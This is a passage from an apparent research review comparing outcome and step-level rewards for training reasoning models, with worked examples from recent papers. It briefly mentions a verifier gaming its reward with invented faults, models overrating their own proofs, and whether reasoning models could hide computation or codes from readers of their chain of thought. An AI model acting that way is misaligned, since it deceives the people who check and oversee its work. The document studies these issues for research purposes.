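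Replacing the answer check does not always cause this damage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered MATH-500 accuracy only from 61.7% to 61.0%, but it didn't improve accuracy on any of the six tests.

### When outcome data are enough

Outcome rewards seem to contain much less information than step rewards, since they give one number for a whole solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this matters less than it seems under certain conditions. They treat the outcome R as the sum of hidden rewards for the H steps. A learner can estimate those rewards by finding the function r that makes the predicted totals fit the observed ones, which means minimizing

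Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

over all the recorded solutions. Here s is the situation before a step and a is the step taken. If there are n recorded solutions and C measures how well they cover the behavior of a new model, then, leaving out terms that don't depend on these quantities, the error in estimating the new model's average reward is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C / n).

Doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as much data to guarantee the same accuracy. This is a large increase, but the data requirement grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps.

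The difficulty is C, the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a step in some situation and how often the old one did. If the new model does something 20% of the time that the old one did 2% of the time, C is at least 10. For a language model, the situation is all the text written so far, so different openings never lead to exactly the same situation. If the new model is twice as likely to choose each of ten steps in a row, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to write the whole sequence, and C is at least 1,024. The bound is useful only if C stays moderate, for example because many differently worded texts amount to the same situation.

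Jia and colleagues also show that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the chance of success, called the advantage, because this reward cannot mislead training. Continuation labels instead estimate the chance of success after the step, and using that as the reward can mislead training. If a model has a 90% chance of success and writes a pointless line, its chance is still 90%, so the line gets a high reward based on the chance of success but none based on the advantage.

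Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because the analysis assumes that each later step blurs the effect of an earlier one. Let η be the largest share of the difference between a good and a bad step that survives one more step, and Δ² the size of the original difference. After H − t further steps, the difference in outcomes is at most η^(H−t) × Δ². With n outcomes, a learner can therefore assess steps no further from the end than about

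H_crit = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the limit is about 55 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only about three more steps. Sampling many solutions from the same starting point doesn't help much either, because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, any number of samples is equivalent to at most five independent ones.

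Both results can be true. Emadi notes that C grows exponentially with length, so the setting falls outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues. The pessimistic result also assumes that the learner judges a step only from how solutions end. A language model can read the step and may recognize an error from what it already knows, which is probably how Fan and colleagues' checker learned from so few outcomes. Neither theorem therefore determines whether a particular language model needs step rewards.

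### Step-wise rubric rewards

The most detailed recent case for rewarding steps comes from Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They began by measuring how often an outcome reward credits or blames the wrong steps. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, wrote solutions to 1,000 problems, and a language model judged every step:

| Final answer | Steps | Right | Wrong |
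|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,928 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Wrong | 3,252 | 49.9% | 50.1% |

An outcome reward encouraged 350 wrong steps and discouraged 1,622 right ones. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

These figures depend on the judge, which had the true final answer. That may have made it more likely to reject steps that led to a different answer. It also treated all earlier steps as correct, so it could approve a step that correctly used a wrong number from an earlier step.

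The team's training method uses a rubric for each problem, which GPT-5 wrote after comparing right and wrong solutions. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric rewards three steps:

1. Multiply the equations to get 12.
2. Expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy).
3. Subtract 2 to get 10.

It also penalizes leaving out the 2 and gives a bonus for finding the answer without solving for x and y. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, identifies which items a solution satisfies and which step each belongs to.

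Let d be the rubric points for step k of solution i, and r the reward for its final answer, with a small part for format. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each token in the step gets the training signal

A = (r − μ)/σ + (d − μ_k)/σ_k,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over all sampled solutions to the problem, and μ_k and σ_k are the same for the points at step k. The first term is ordinary GRPO. The second raises or lowers the signal for one step.

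Suppose a model writes eight solutions and four have the right answer. In the second step, six solutions expand the product correctly and earn 0.27 points each, and two forget the 2 and lose 1 point each. Ignoring the bonus, the signals for that step are:

| Final answer | Second step | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 |
| Wrong | Correct | −1 + 0.58 = −0.42 |
| Wrong | Forgets the 2 | −1 − 1.73 = −2.73 |

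A correct step in a failed solution is still discouraged, but much less than the error. The method also compares steps by position, so it works best when, for example, the second step does the same job in every solution.

These are the average scores on six mathematics tests after training with different rewards:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 67.26% | 72.31% |
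| Answer and rubric score for the whole response | 68.96% | 73.06% |
| Answer and rubric score for each step | 72.53% | 75.81% |

Assigning rubric scores to individual steps instead of the whole response added 3.57 points for the smaller model and 2.75 for the larger. Both methods used the same rubrics and judge, so the extra information in the rubrics can't explain these gains. The step rewards don't have to be very accurate. Two authors agreed with the judge on 89.3% of rubric items and, where both named a step, on 80.7% of the steps. With a 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, step rewards still had an advantage of about 2 points over whole-response scores.

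It is less clear that the gains came from more valid reasoning. On AIME 2025, the share of problems with a right answer and only correct steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but this is a difference of only a few problems (10 of 29 compared with 14 of 30). The model trained on whole-response scores also fell into repetitive checking in 48.1% of its attempts on that test, compared with 26.5% for the model trained on step scores. Among attempts without such loops, the two were about equally accurate (53.4% and 52.8%), so much of the gain on this test may come from the model moving on after finishing a step.

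Another result in the same study suggests that the kind of step reward matters. GRPO-VPS rewards steps according to the model's own estimated probability of the correct answer, which measures progress toward the answer rather than the step's validity. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised the 8B model's average by 3.1 points but lowered the 32B model's by 0.3.

### Keeping the answer check in charge

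Other recent methods also rely mainly on the final answer. Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, because final answers then give GRPO no training signal. Such failures are common on hard problems. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 79.2% of the problems in one large training set.

Their abstract reports that average accuracy improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gains were about 3.0 and 1.6. The larger model's biggest relative gain was on AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, or one more problem out of 30. It gained less than 1 point on each of GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. On MATH-500, the smaller model scored 41.6% with their method and 44.4% with Dr. GRPO,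 a variant of GRPO that uses no step scores.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores on every problem but limit what a wrong solution can gain from them. One of their problems is to maximize

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. A model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 0.75, with tidy reasoning that earned a process score of 0.736. The average score among wrong solutions to this problem was 0.643. The method subtracts that average, leaving a bonus of only 0.093, so the solution gets credit for being better than other failures but not for sounding plausible.

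With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ten random seeds, this method scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 69.7% and 52.0% for training on outcomes alone. It used half as many sampled solutions per problem. The gains on AIME were less certain, and on AIME 2024 the method did no better than a version without the subtraction.

In one small study, step rewards worked better alone than combined with an outcome reward. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and rewarded the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution. This reward is harder to exploit than a learned one because the reference numbers are fixed.

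| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The mixture with the least step supervision did worse than rewarding only the answer. The team suggests that the two signals conflicted, but it doesn't report repeated runs that would rule out chance.

Training on steps alone produced fewer valid traces than training on answers alone, contrary to the abstract's claim that step rewards also make traces more valid. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the traces were valid after training on steps alone, 40% after training on answers alone, and 60% with the 90% mixture. The model trained on steps alone wrote many unnecessary steps and sometimes contradicted itself. It may have answered more questions correctly because its traces contained the right intermediate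 numbers, even though they were poor arguments. That would fit the storage explanation, but the team did not test it by changing the numbers.

### Do longer problems gain more?

If outcome rewards make early mistakes hard to identify, step rewards should help more on longer problems. Xie and colleagues report this pattern for their 8B model. Across the six tests, the gain over whole-response scoring correlated strongly with the average number of steps (r = 0.91). When they divided OlympiadBench into five groups by the length of the original model's responses, the gain rose from 0.7 points in the shortest group to 13.4 in the longest.

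The larger model doesn't follow this pattern:

| Test | Average steps | Gain, 8B | Gain, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The 32B model gained almost nothing on the longest responses and a lot on the shortest. Even for the 8B model, length may not be the cause. Longer responses often come from harder problems, and they can contain more of the repetitive checking that step rewards reduced. In the longest group, the model trained on step scores wrote an average of 3,645 tokens, compared with 5,933 for the model trained on whole-response scores.

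Solutions that average three or four steps are also far too short to test Emadi's prediction about early steps in long solutions. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' solutions were longer, but they averaged between 12 and 18 steps on every test, which leaves little variation in length to compare. A better test would vary the length of one kind of problem, as the iGSM experiments did.

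## Training models to write proofs that survive checking

When a problem asks for a proof, there is no final number to check, so developers have to judge the reasoning itself, using either another language model or software that checks formal logic.

Models trained in these ways can write proofs that experts or software accept. It is less clear whether this training also helps models reach right answers. The few controlled comparisons suggest that it usually does, by a few points.

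### A verifier and a check on the verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a model to write them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details
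- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap.

They trained the verifier to read a problem and a proof, list the proof's faults, and predict the score. If a mathematician gave the proof s and the verifier predicted s′, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and justifying it with faults that don't exist. The team therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating. The average rating of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores stayed just as accurate. But the second verifier supplied those ratings, so they are not independent evidence that the reports improved.

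In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores. The verifier read each proof many times. If the second check confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring reports, the proof got that low score, and if it confirmed no reported fault, the proof got a 1. Repeated reading makes the verifier less likely to miss a fault, but it doesn't help with a kind of fault the verifier never recognizes.

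### The reward for a proof with a gap

The proof-writing model also has to assess its own proof. When Shao and colleagues first asked a model to do both at once, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is a rating of how accurate the model's written self-assessment is. An answer in the wrong format receives no reward.

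Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and the model writes:

> n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). One of any two neighboring whole numbers is even, so the product is even. It is therefore divisible by 6.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because 4 is even but not divisible by 6. The proof also needs the fact that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. Suppose the verifier scores this proof 0.5, and m is 1 if the self-assessment is accurate and 0 if it isn't.

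| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gap | Calls the proof complete, score 1 | 0.38 + 0 = 0.38 |
| Has the gap | Objects to the factorization, which is correct, score 0.5 | 0.38 + 0 = 0.38 |
| Has the gap | Points out the gap, score 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Gap filled | Calls the proof complete, score 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |

The model earns an extra 0.24 for admitting the gap and another 0.38 for filling it. It therefore does best by finding and repairing faults before submitting the proof.

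The verifier has to read the steps, but unlike a process reward model, it gives only one score, to the whole proof.

### Competition results and repeated revision

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians graded its proofs, so these results don't depend on DeepSeek's verifier being right.

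The results depend on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, based on the faults it had found. It stopped after 16 rounds, or sooner if a proof passed all 64 checks.

In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist up to seven times. The average score rose substantially, but their own verifier did the scoring.

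In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried DeepSeek's search method on their own 4-billion-parameter model, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. The model's average grade on a set of olympiad proofs rose from 40.0% to 54.0%, but the search used 17 times as many tokens. A human evaluator who read some of the proofs found that the search mainly corrected serious but fixable mistakes.

The same method lowered the model's accuracy from 66.3% to 58.3% on problems where only the final answer counts. Qu and colleagues explain that good answers to such problems often skip details or make reasonable simplifying assumptions. The method rejects those solutions in favor of ones that look more rigorous but may be less accurate. However, gpt-oss-20b improved from 61.5% to 69.8% with the same method.

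### The missing comparison

DeepSeek's results show that a model can learn from a verifier's scores to write valid proofs. They don't show that this training works better than rewarding final answers, because Shao and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model with final-answer rewards. They compared their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which differ from it in many respects.

QED-Nano provides some evidence on this question. Qu and colleagues started with a Qwen3 model that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned it on proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then trained it with GRPO, using a grader that scored each whole proof out of seven according to a rubric.

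| Stage of training | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After GRPO | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

GRPO raised final-answer accuracy by 10 points, although the team did not train the model on problems that ask only for an answer. Learning to write better proofs may therefore have made the model better at finding answers. The team did not test whether the same amount of training on final answers would have helped as much or more.

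### The submitted proof and the private trace

DeepSeek's verifier is given only the problem and the submitted proof, so a model can make mistakes in its private reasoning trace without lowering its score, as long as the submitted proof is valid. While working on n³ − n, for example, the model could try a few values of n, get one wrong, and abandon a plan that doesn't work, then still receive full credit for a valid proof.

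The verifier's score is therefore an outcome reward for the private trace, with a proof as the outcome instead of a number. Like other outcome rewards, it may favor valid steps, especially since a proof is much harder to reach by luck than a number. But the competition results don't show how much of the private trace was valid, or how much of it the model needed.

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a free-form analysis, which the checker ignores. It then writes a list of formal steps, each with its premises, its conclusion and the rule that connects them. The rewards apply only to the text of these formal steps.

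### Proofs that software can check

A language model that judges proofs can accept faulty ones or reject correct ones. *ProofVerifier* reports that verifiers early in training often accept proofs too readily, which would encourage bluffing if their verdicts were used as a training reward. The Lean-based system in *LeanSide* (2026) rarely missed a faulty proof, but it marked 11 of 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. Using those mistaken verdicts as a reward would discourage valid work.

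Lean is a programming language for mathematics that avoids the need for such judgments once a proof is written in it. The author states a theorem as a goal, then gives commands called tactics, which close the goal or break it into smaller ones. In this short example, `hp` is the assumption that p is true and `hq` is the assumption that q is true:

| Line of the proof | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
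| `theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by` | p and q together |
| `constructor` | p, then q |
| `exact hp` | q |
| `exact hq` | Nothing |

If the third line were `exact hq`, Lean would reject it, because `hq` proves q and the current goal is p. At the end, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof again. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to check the steps.

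Models can now meet this standard of validity on some hard problems. Shao and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs and solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, so mathematicians had to check them.

### Turning Lean's checks into labels for prose

Most mathematical reasoning is in prose, which Lean can't check. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) still used Lean to label prose. They asked Claude models to prove theorems in numbered steps, writing each step once in ordinary language and once in Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the formal version.

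The fifth step of a six-step group theory proof was an unjustified claim that an operation left an element unchanged. Lean accepted the formal versions of steps 1 to 4 and rejected step 5. The prose versions of steps 1 to 4 were therefore labeled correct, and those of steps 5 and 6 incorrect.

A formal step can also fail because of a syntax error, even when the mathematics is sound. A second model read Lean's error messages, tried once to repair such errors, and classified the remaining failures. The final collection has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labeled steps, with no human labels.

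The labels for correct proofs seem much more reliable than those for incorrect ones. In a check of 99 proofs before the last round of filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of the 52 labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. The team then removed failure types that were mostly about formal language, but Claude still judged 26 of 60 rejected steps sound among the two most common types that remained.

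This is a reason to be cautious about other counts of invalid steps that rely on translating the steps into formal language. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with right answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. Some of those steps may have been valid but badly translated.

The labels were useful despite the noise. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B to check proofs in prose, using either their own labels or the human labels from OpenAI's process supervision study. They trained another version to solve problems for the same number of updates, with a reward for final answers.

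| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 |
| Final answers | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 |
| Human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 |
| Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 |

Training on final answers raised the model's problem-solving accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5% but made it no better at checking proofs. Lean labels led to the best results on four of the study's five benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble the ones that people had labeled.

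Better checking only slightly improved the selection of finished proofs. Using the verifier trained on Lean labels to select from 16 olympiad proofs gave a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random selection. The team did not use the verifier to train a model to write proofs.

### Training on formally checked steps

For simpler logic problems, an automated solver can check each step directly. Suppose the rules say that managers and engineers have access to a building, and that Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might conclude that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager. If the step's premises are φ₁, …, φₖ and its conclusion is c, the solver tests whether

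φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₖ ∧ ¬c

can be true. Here it can, because people who are not managers may still have access as engineers, so the step is invalid. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows from the premises.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used formal checks to make the comparison that DeepSeek's study lacks. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. One got full reward for a right answer. The other got full reward only if the answer was right and every step passed the check, and 0.3 if the answer was right but a step failed.

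The models were tested on ProverQA, a set of logic problems, and on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A language model judged whether the tested models' reasoning was sound.

| Test | Answer reward: right answers | Of all problems, right and sound | Step reward: right answers | Of all problems, right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | 91.3% | 22.0% | 93.0% | 76.1% |
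| ProverQA, extra hard | 87.0% | 11.9% | 91.9% | 56.1% |
| Puzzles, 4 people | 99.8% | 69.1% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| Puzzles, 8 people | 94.3% | 47.9% | 97.4% | 80.9% |

The answer reward produced a model that usually gave the right answer but reasoned badly. Getting the right answer with bad reasoning is easier on ProverQA than in most mathematics, because the team kept only problems whose answer was true or false. Checking the steps made the reasoning much sounder but hardly changed accuracy on the easier tests. It improved accuracy more on the extra-hard problems and the eight-person puzzles, both of which were harder than anything in training. This is some of the best evidence that learning to write valid steps improves generalization.

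However, the two models also wrote in different formats. The one trained on steps had to list the premises and the rule for each conclusion, which could have helped even if the steps weren't checked. Zhang and colleagues helped separate the two effects by removing the reward for verified steps while keeping the reward for steps that supported a right answer. Accuracy on hard ProverQA problems fell from 44.9% to 37.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 92.6% to 90.3% for Qwen3-8B.

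The gains are smaller when models write their proofs in Lean. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, compared a reward for complete proofs with one that also penalized the tactics in failed proofs, more heavily from the first error onward. Across two models, two benchmarks and two limits on the number of attempts, the penalty added between 0 and 1.4 points. One likely reason is that Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so rewarding only complete proofs already rules out invalid steps.

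Partial credit can matter a lot when complete success is rare. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes models that write programs along with proofs that the programs work. Rewarding models for each condition they proved led to success on 93.5% of code-writing tasks, compared with 71.0% for an all-or-nothing reward. On a task of repairing existing annotations, the difference was only 1.5 points.

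In the same study, fine-tuning on complete, correct proofs made the model worse. According to the paper, this happened because a finished proof shows what a successful repair looks like, but not which repair to try when an attempt is failing.

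## How much large reasoning models depend on the steps they write

Much of the most tightly controlled evidence comes from small models. The leading models are thousands of times larger and learn from vast amounts of ordinary text before being trained to reason. They also write their traces in ordinary language, which a program can't check step by step, so Puduppully and colleagues chose artificial arithmetic instead. Developers of commercial models often show users only a summary of the trace, so outsiders can't read or edit the original.

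Even large models seem to need written steps for long calculations, because making a model larger only slightly increases how much sequential work it can do without writing. On easy problems, most individual steps have no measurable effect on the outcome, but the model may still need them.

### Answering without writing

To measure what a model can do without written steps, researchers have to stop it from reasoning in its answer. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave each model ten example problems and told it to answer immediately in a fixed format. One test set contained competition problems, but many of them needed only basic algebra and some arithmetic, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can solve hard competition problems without writing out steps.

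Results like these can be compared on a common scale using a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that the model's time horizon in mathematics is "much higher" with written reasoning than without it. The public version of the report doesn't give either figure.

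In arithmetic tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 solved only about half of the problems with five to seven nested operations when they had to answer immediately. This gives a rough idea of how much models can do without writing out steps. They can do much more with written reasoning. GPT-5, for example, could add more than 2,000 numbers in a row in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues.

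These limits are surprisingly close to those of the small iGSM model trained without traces, which solved more than half of the problems with ten operations. The comparison is uneven, because the small model was trained on millions of problems of one kind and handled only small numbers. Still, it suggests that having thousands of times more parameters does not let a model do proportionally more steps without writing them out.

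### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure this limit. They break a model's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Written tokens count as readable, so each one ends a chain.

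Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output only multiplies and adds.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply; replace negatives | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply; add four numbers in two rounds; replace negatives | 4 |
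| Output | Multiply; add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

The total depth is 9. Adding four numbers takes two rounds because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding 4,096 numbers this way takes only 12 rounds, so making a layer wider hardly increases the depth. Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that the depth is at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but is only about 2.6 times as deep. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the limit for a text of T tokens is

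11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations.

A depth of 11,662 doesn't mean the model can carry out 11,662 steps of reasoning. Most of these operations are rounds of addition inside a layer, and a single useful step, such as adding two numbers from a word problem, may take several layers. The depth is also the maximum the design allows, and a trained model may use much less.

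Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the definition and gave an approximate formula for a standard transformer. With L layers, d numbers in the internal state for each token, and a text of S tokens, and rounding each logarithm up,

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17).

Suppose a model has 60 layers, a state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 sequential operations. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning can make the whole computation up to 10,000 times as deep, or about 52 million sequential operations, but any chain of more than 5,160 operations has to pass through the text.

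No open reasoning model in Sheffield and colleagues' survey had a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They can't calculate depth for closed models, but they cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so they think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those earlier models.

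Other designs, such as latent reasoning, could remove the limit. In latent reasoning, a model passes its internal state directly to the next step instead of turning it into a token. If the 60-layer model did this 10,000 times, its opaque depth would be about 52 million. Such a model could do a long calculation without writing any of it down, and experiments on today's models would not reliably show whether it needed its visible steps.

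The measure also has flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to their definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of very small computations.

More importantly for the content-irrelevance claim, low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it from human text, even if later training makes the trace hard to follow. Their measure shows that results must pass through the text, but the text could be a bad argument that happens to contain the right numbers.

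Anthropic has some evidence that those results depend on the ordinary meaning of the text. Replacing Mythos Preview's thinking text with a paraphrase did not lower its performance on mathematics problems, so the model can't have been relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording lowered accuracy in open models, but their rewording also removed many expressions of doubt. Neither test shows that the steps were valid, since a false step is still false after paraphrasing.

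### The chance of success along a trace

Serial depth says when a model must write something, but not which parts of a trace help. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured this by stopping a trace at many points and letting the same model finish it again and again. They call the chance of a right answer from a given point the potential. For a problem x and the part of the trace c written before token t,

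pot(c, x) = P(right answer | x, c).

They estimated the chance from 128 continuations at each point. If the true chance is 50%, the estimate will usually be within about 9 percentage points.

One of their examples comes from AIME 1989. The problem becomes easy with the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

The identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² reduces √(28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1) to 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. If a model rarely finds this identity but can do the remaining arithmetic, its chance of reaching the correct answer (the potential) should jump when the identity appears in the trace.

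Bachmann and colleagues looked for such jumps in traces that six models wrote for AIME 2024. They kept only traces that reached the right answer on problems the model sometimes got wrong. The table shows how often the potential rose steadily, rose sharply, fell sharply, or stayed near zero until the very end. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Late rise only |
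|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Most traces did not make steady progress. According to the paper, reasoning models also take more wrong turns, but the table doesn't support this well. Qwen3-32B had fewer sharp falls in potential than either Llama model, and its potential more often rose steadily.

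Some of the changes in potential are easy to understand. In a problem about the dimensions of a box, Qwen2.5-7B first used a standard inequality that was valid but gave a bound too weak to solve the problem, and the potential fell sharply. It rose when the model wrote that two of the dimensions had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. A valid step can lower the chance of success if it leads in an unhelpful direction.

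Other changes in the potential don't match what a person would find difficult. In one trace, a Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the first unknown, which raised the potential only slightly. The potential rose more when the model substituted that value to find the second unknown and added the two.

Late rises in the chance of a correct answer usually come from guesses. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace that never improved its chances, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating that its reasoning didn't support it. For two Qwen2.5 models, such guesses greatly inflated scores that count a problem as solved if any of many attempts is right. The same issue led Wen and colleagues to have a judge check the reasoning.

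### Why a rising chance can mislead

A rise in the potential of successful traces is not by itself evidence that their content helped. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential can never fall along traces that end in a right answer. The reason is partly selection. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success and picks one of two approaches at random. One leads to a right answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Across all traces, the average potential after the choice is still 50%. But four fifths of the successful traces took the better approach, so their average potential is

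0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

Selecting the successful traces raised the average by 18 points. The size and position of the jumps are more informative than the overall rise because they show which choices distinguished successful traces from failed ones.

A flat potential can also be misleading. If a model always does a long multiplication correctly, its chance of success is the same before and after writing it out, but the multiplication may still be essential because the rest of the solution needs the product.

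Giving one model's steps to another is a better test, because the second model might not have produced those steps itself. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening parts of traces by Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. With as little as 20% of a trace, the small model solved problems it had previously failed. It gained more from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same model family, but it also gained from gpt-oss-20b, whose traces look quite different. The gain from gpt-oss-20b is hard to explain by a stylistic habit that helps only within one family.

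But the team didn't give the small model equally long openings with false steps. Some of the gain may also come from work the stronger model had already done. This is especially likely in a second version of the experiment, which used parts of the clean solution Qwen3-235B wrote after thinking.

### Steps that look important and steps that change the outcome

If a few steps do most of the work, a reader might hope to recognize them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do so. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, the difference it makes to the chance of some result:

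advantage = P(result | trace including the step) − P(result | trace before the step).

The result can be either a correct answer or whatever answer the original trace reached, right or wrong. Most of their tests used the original trace's answer, so an important step in a failed solution is often the one that commits the model to its mistake.

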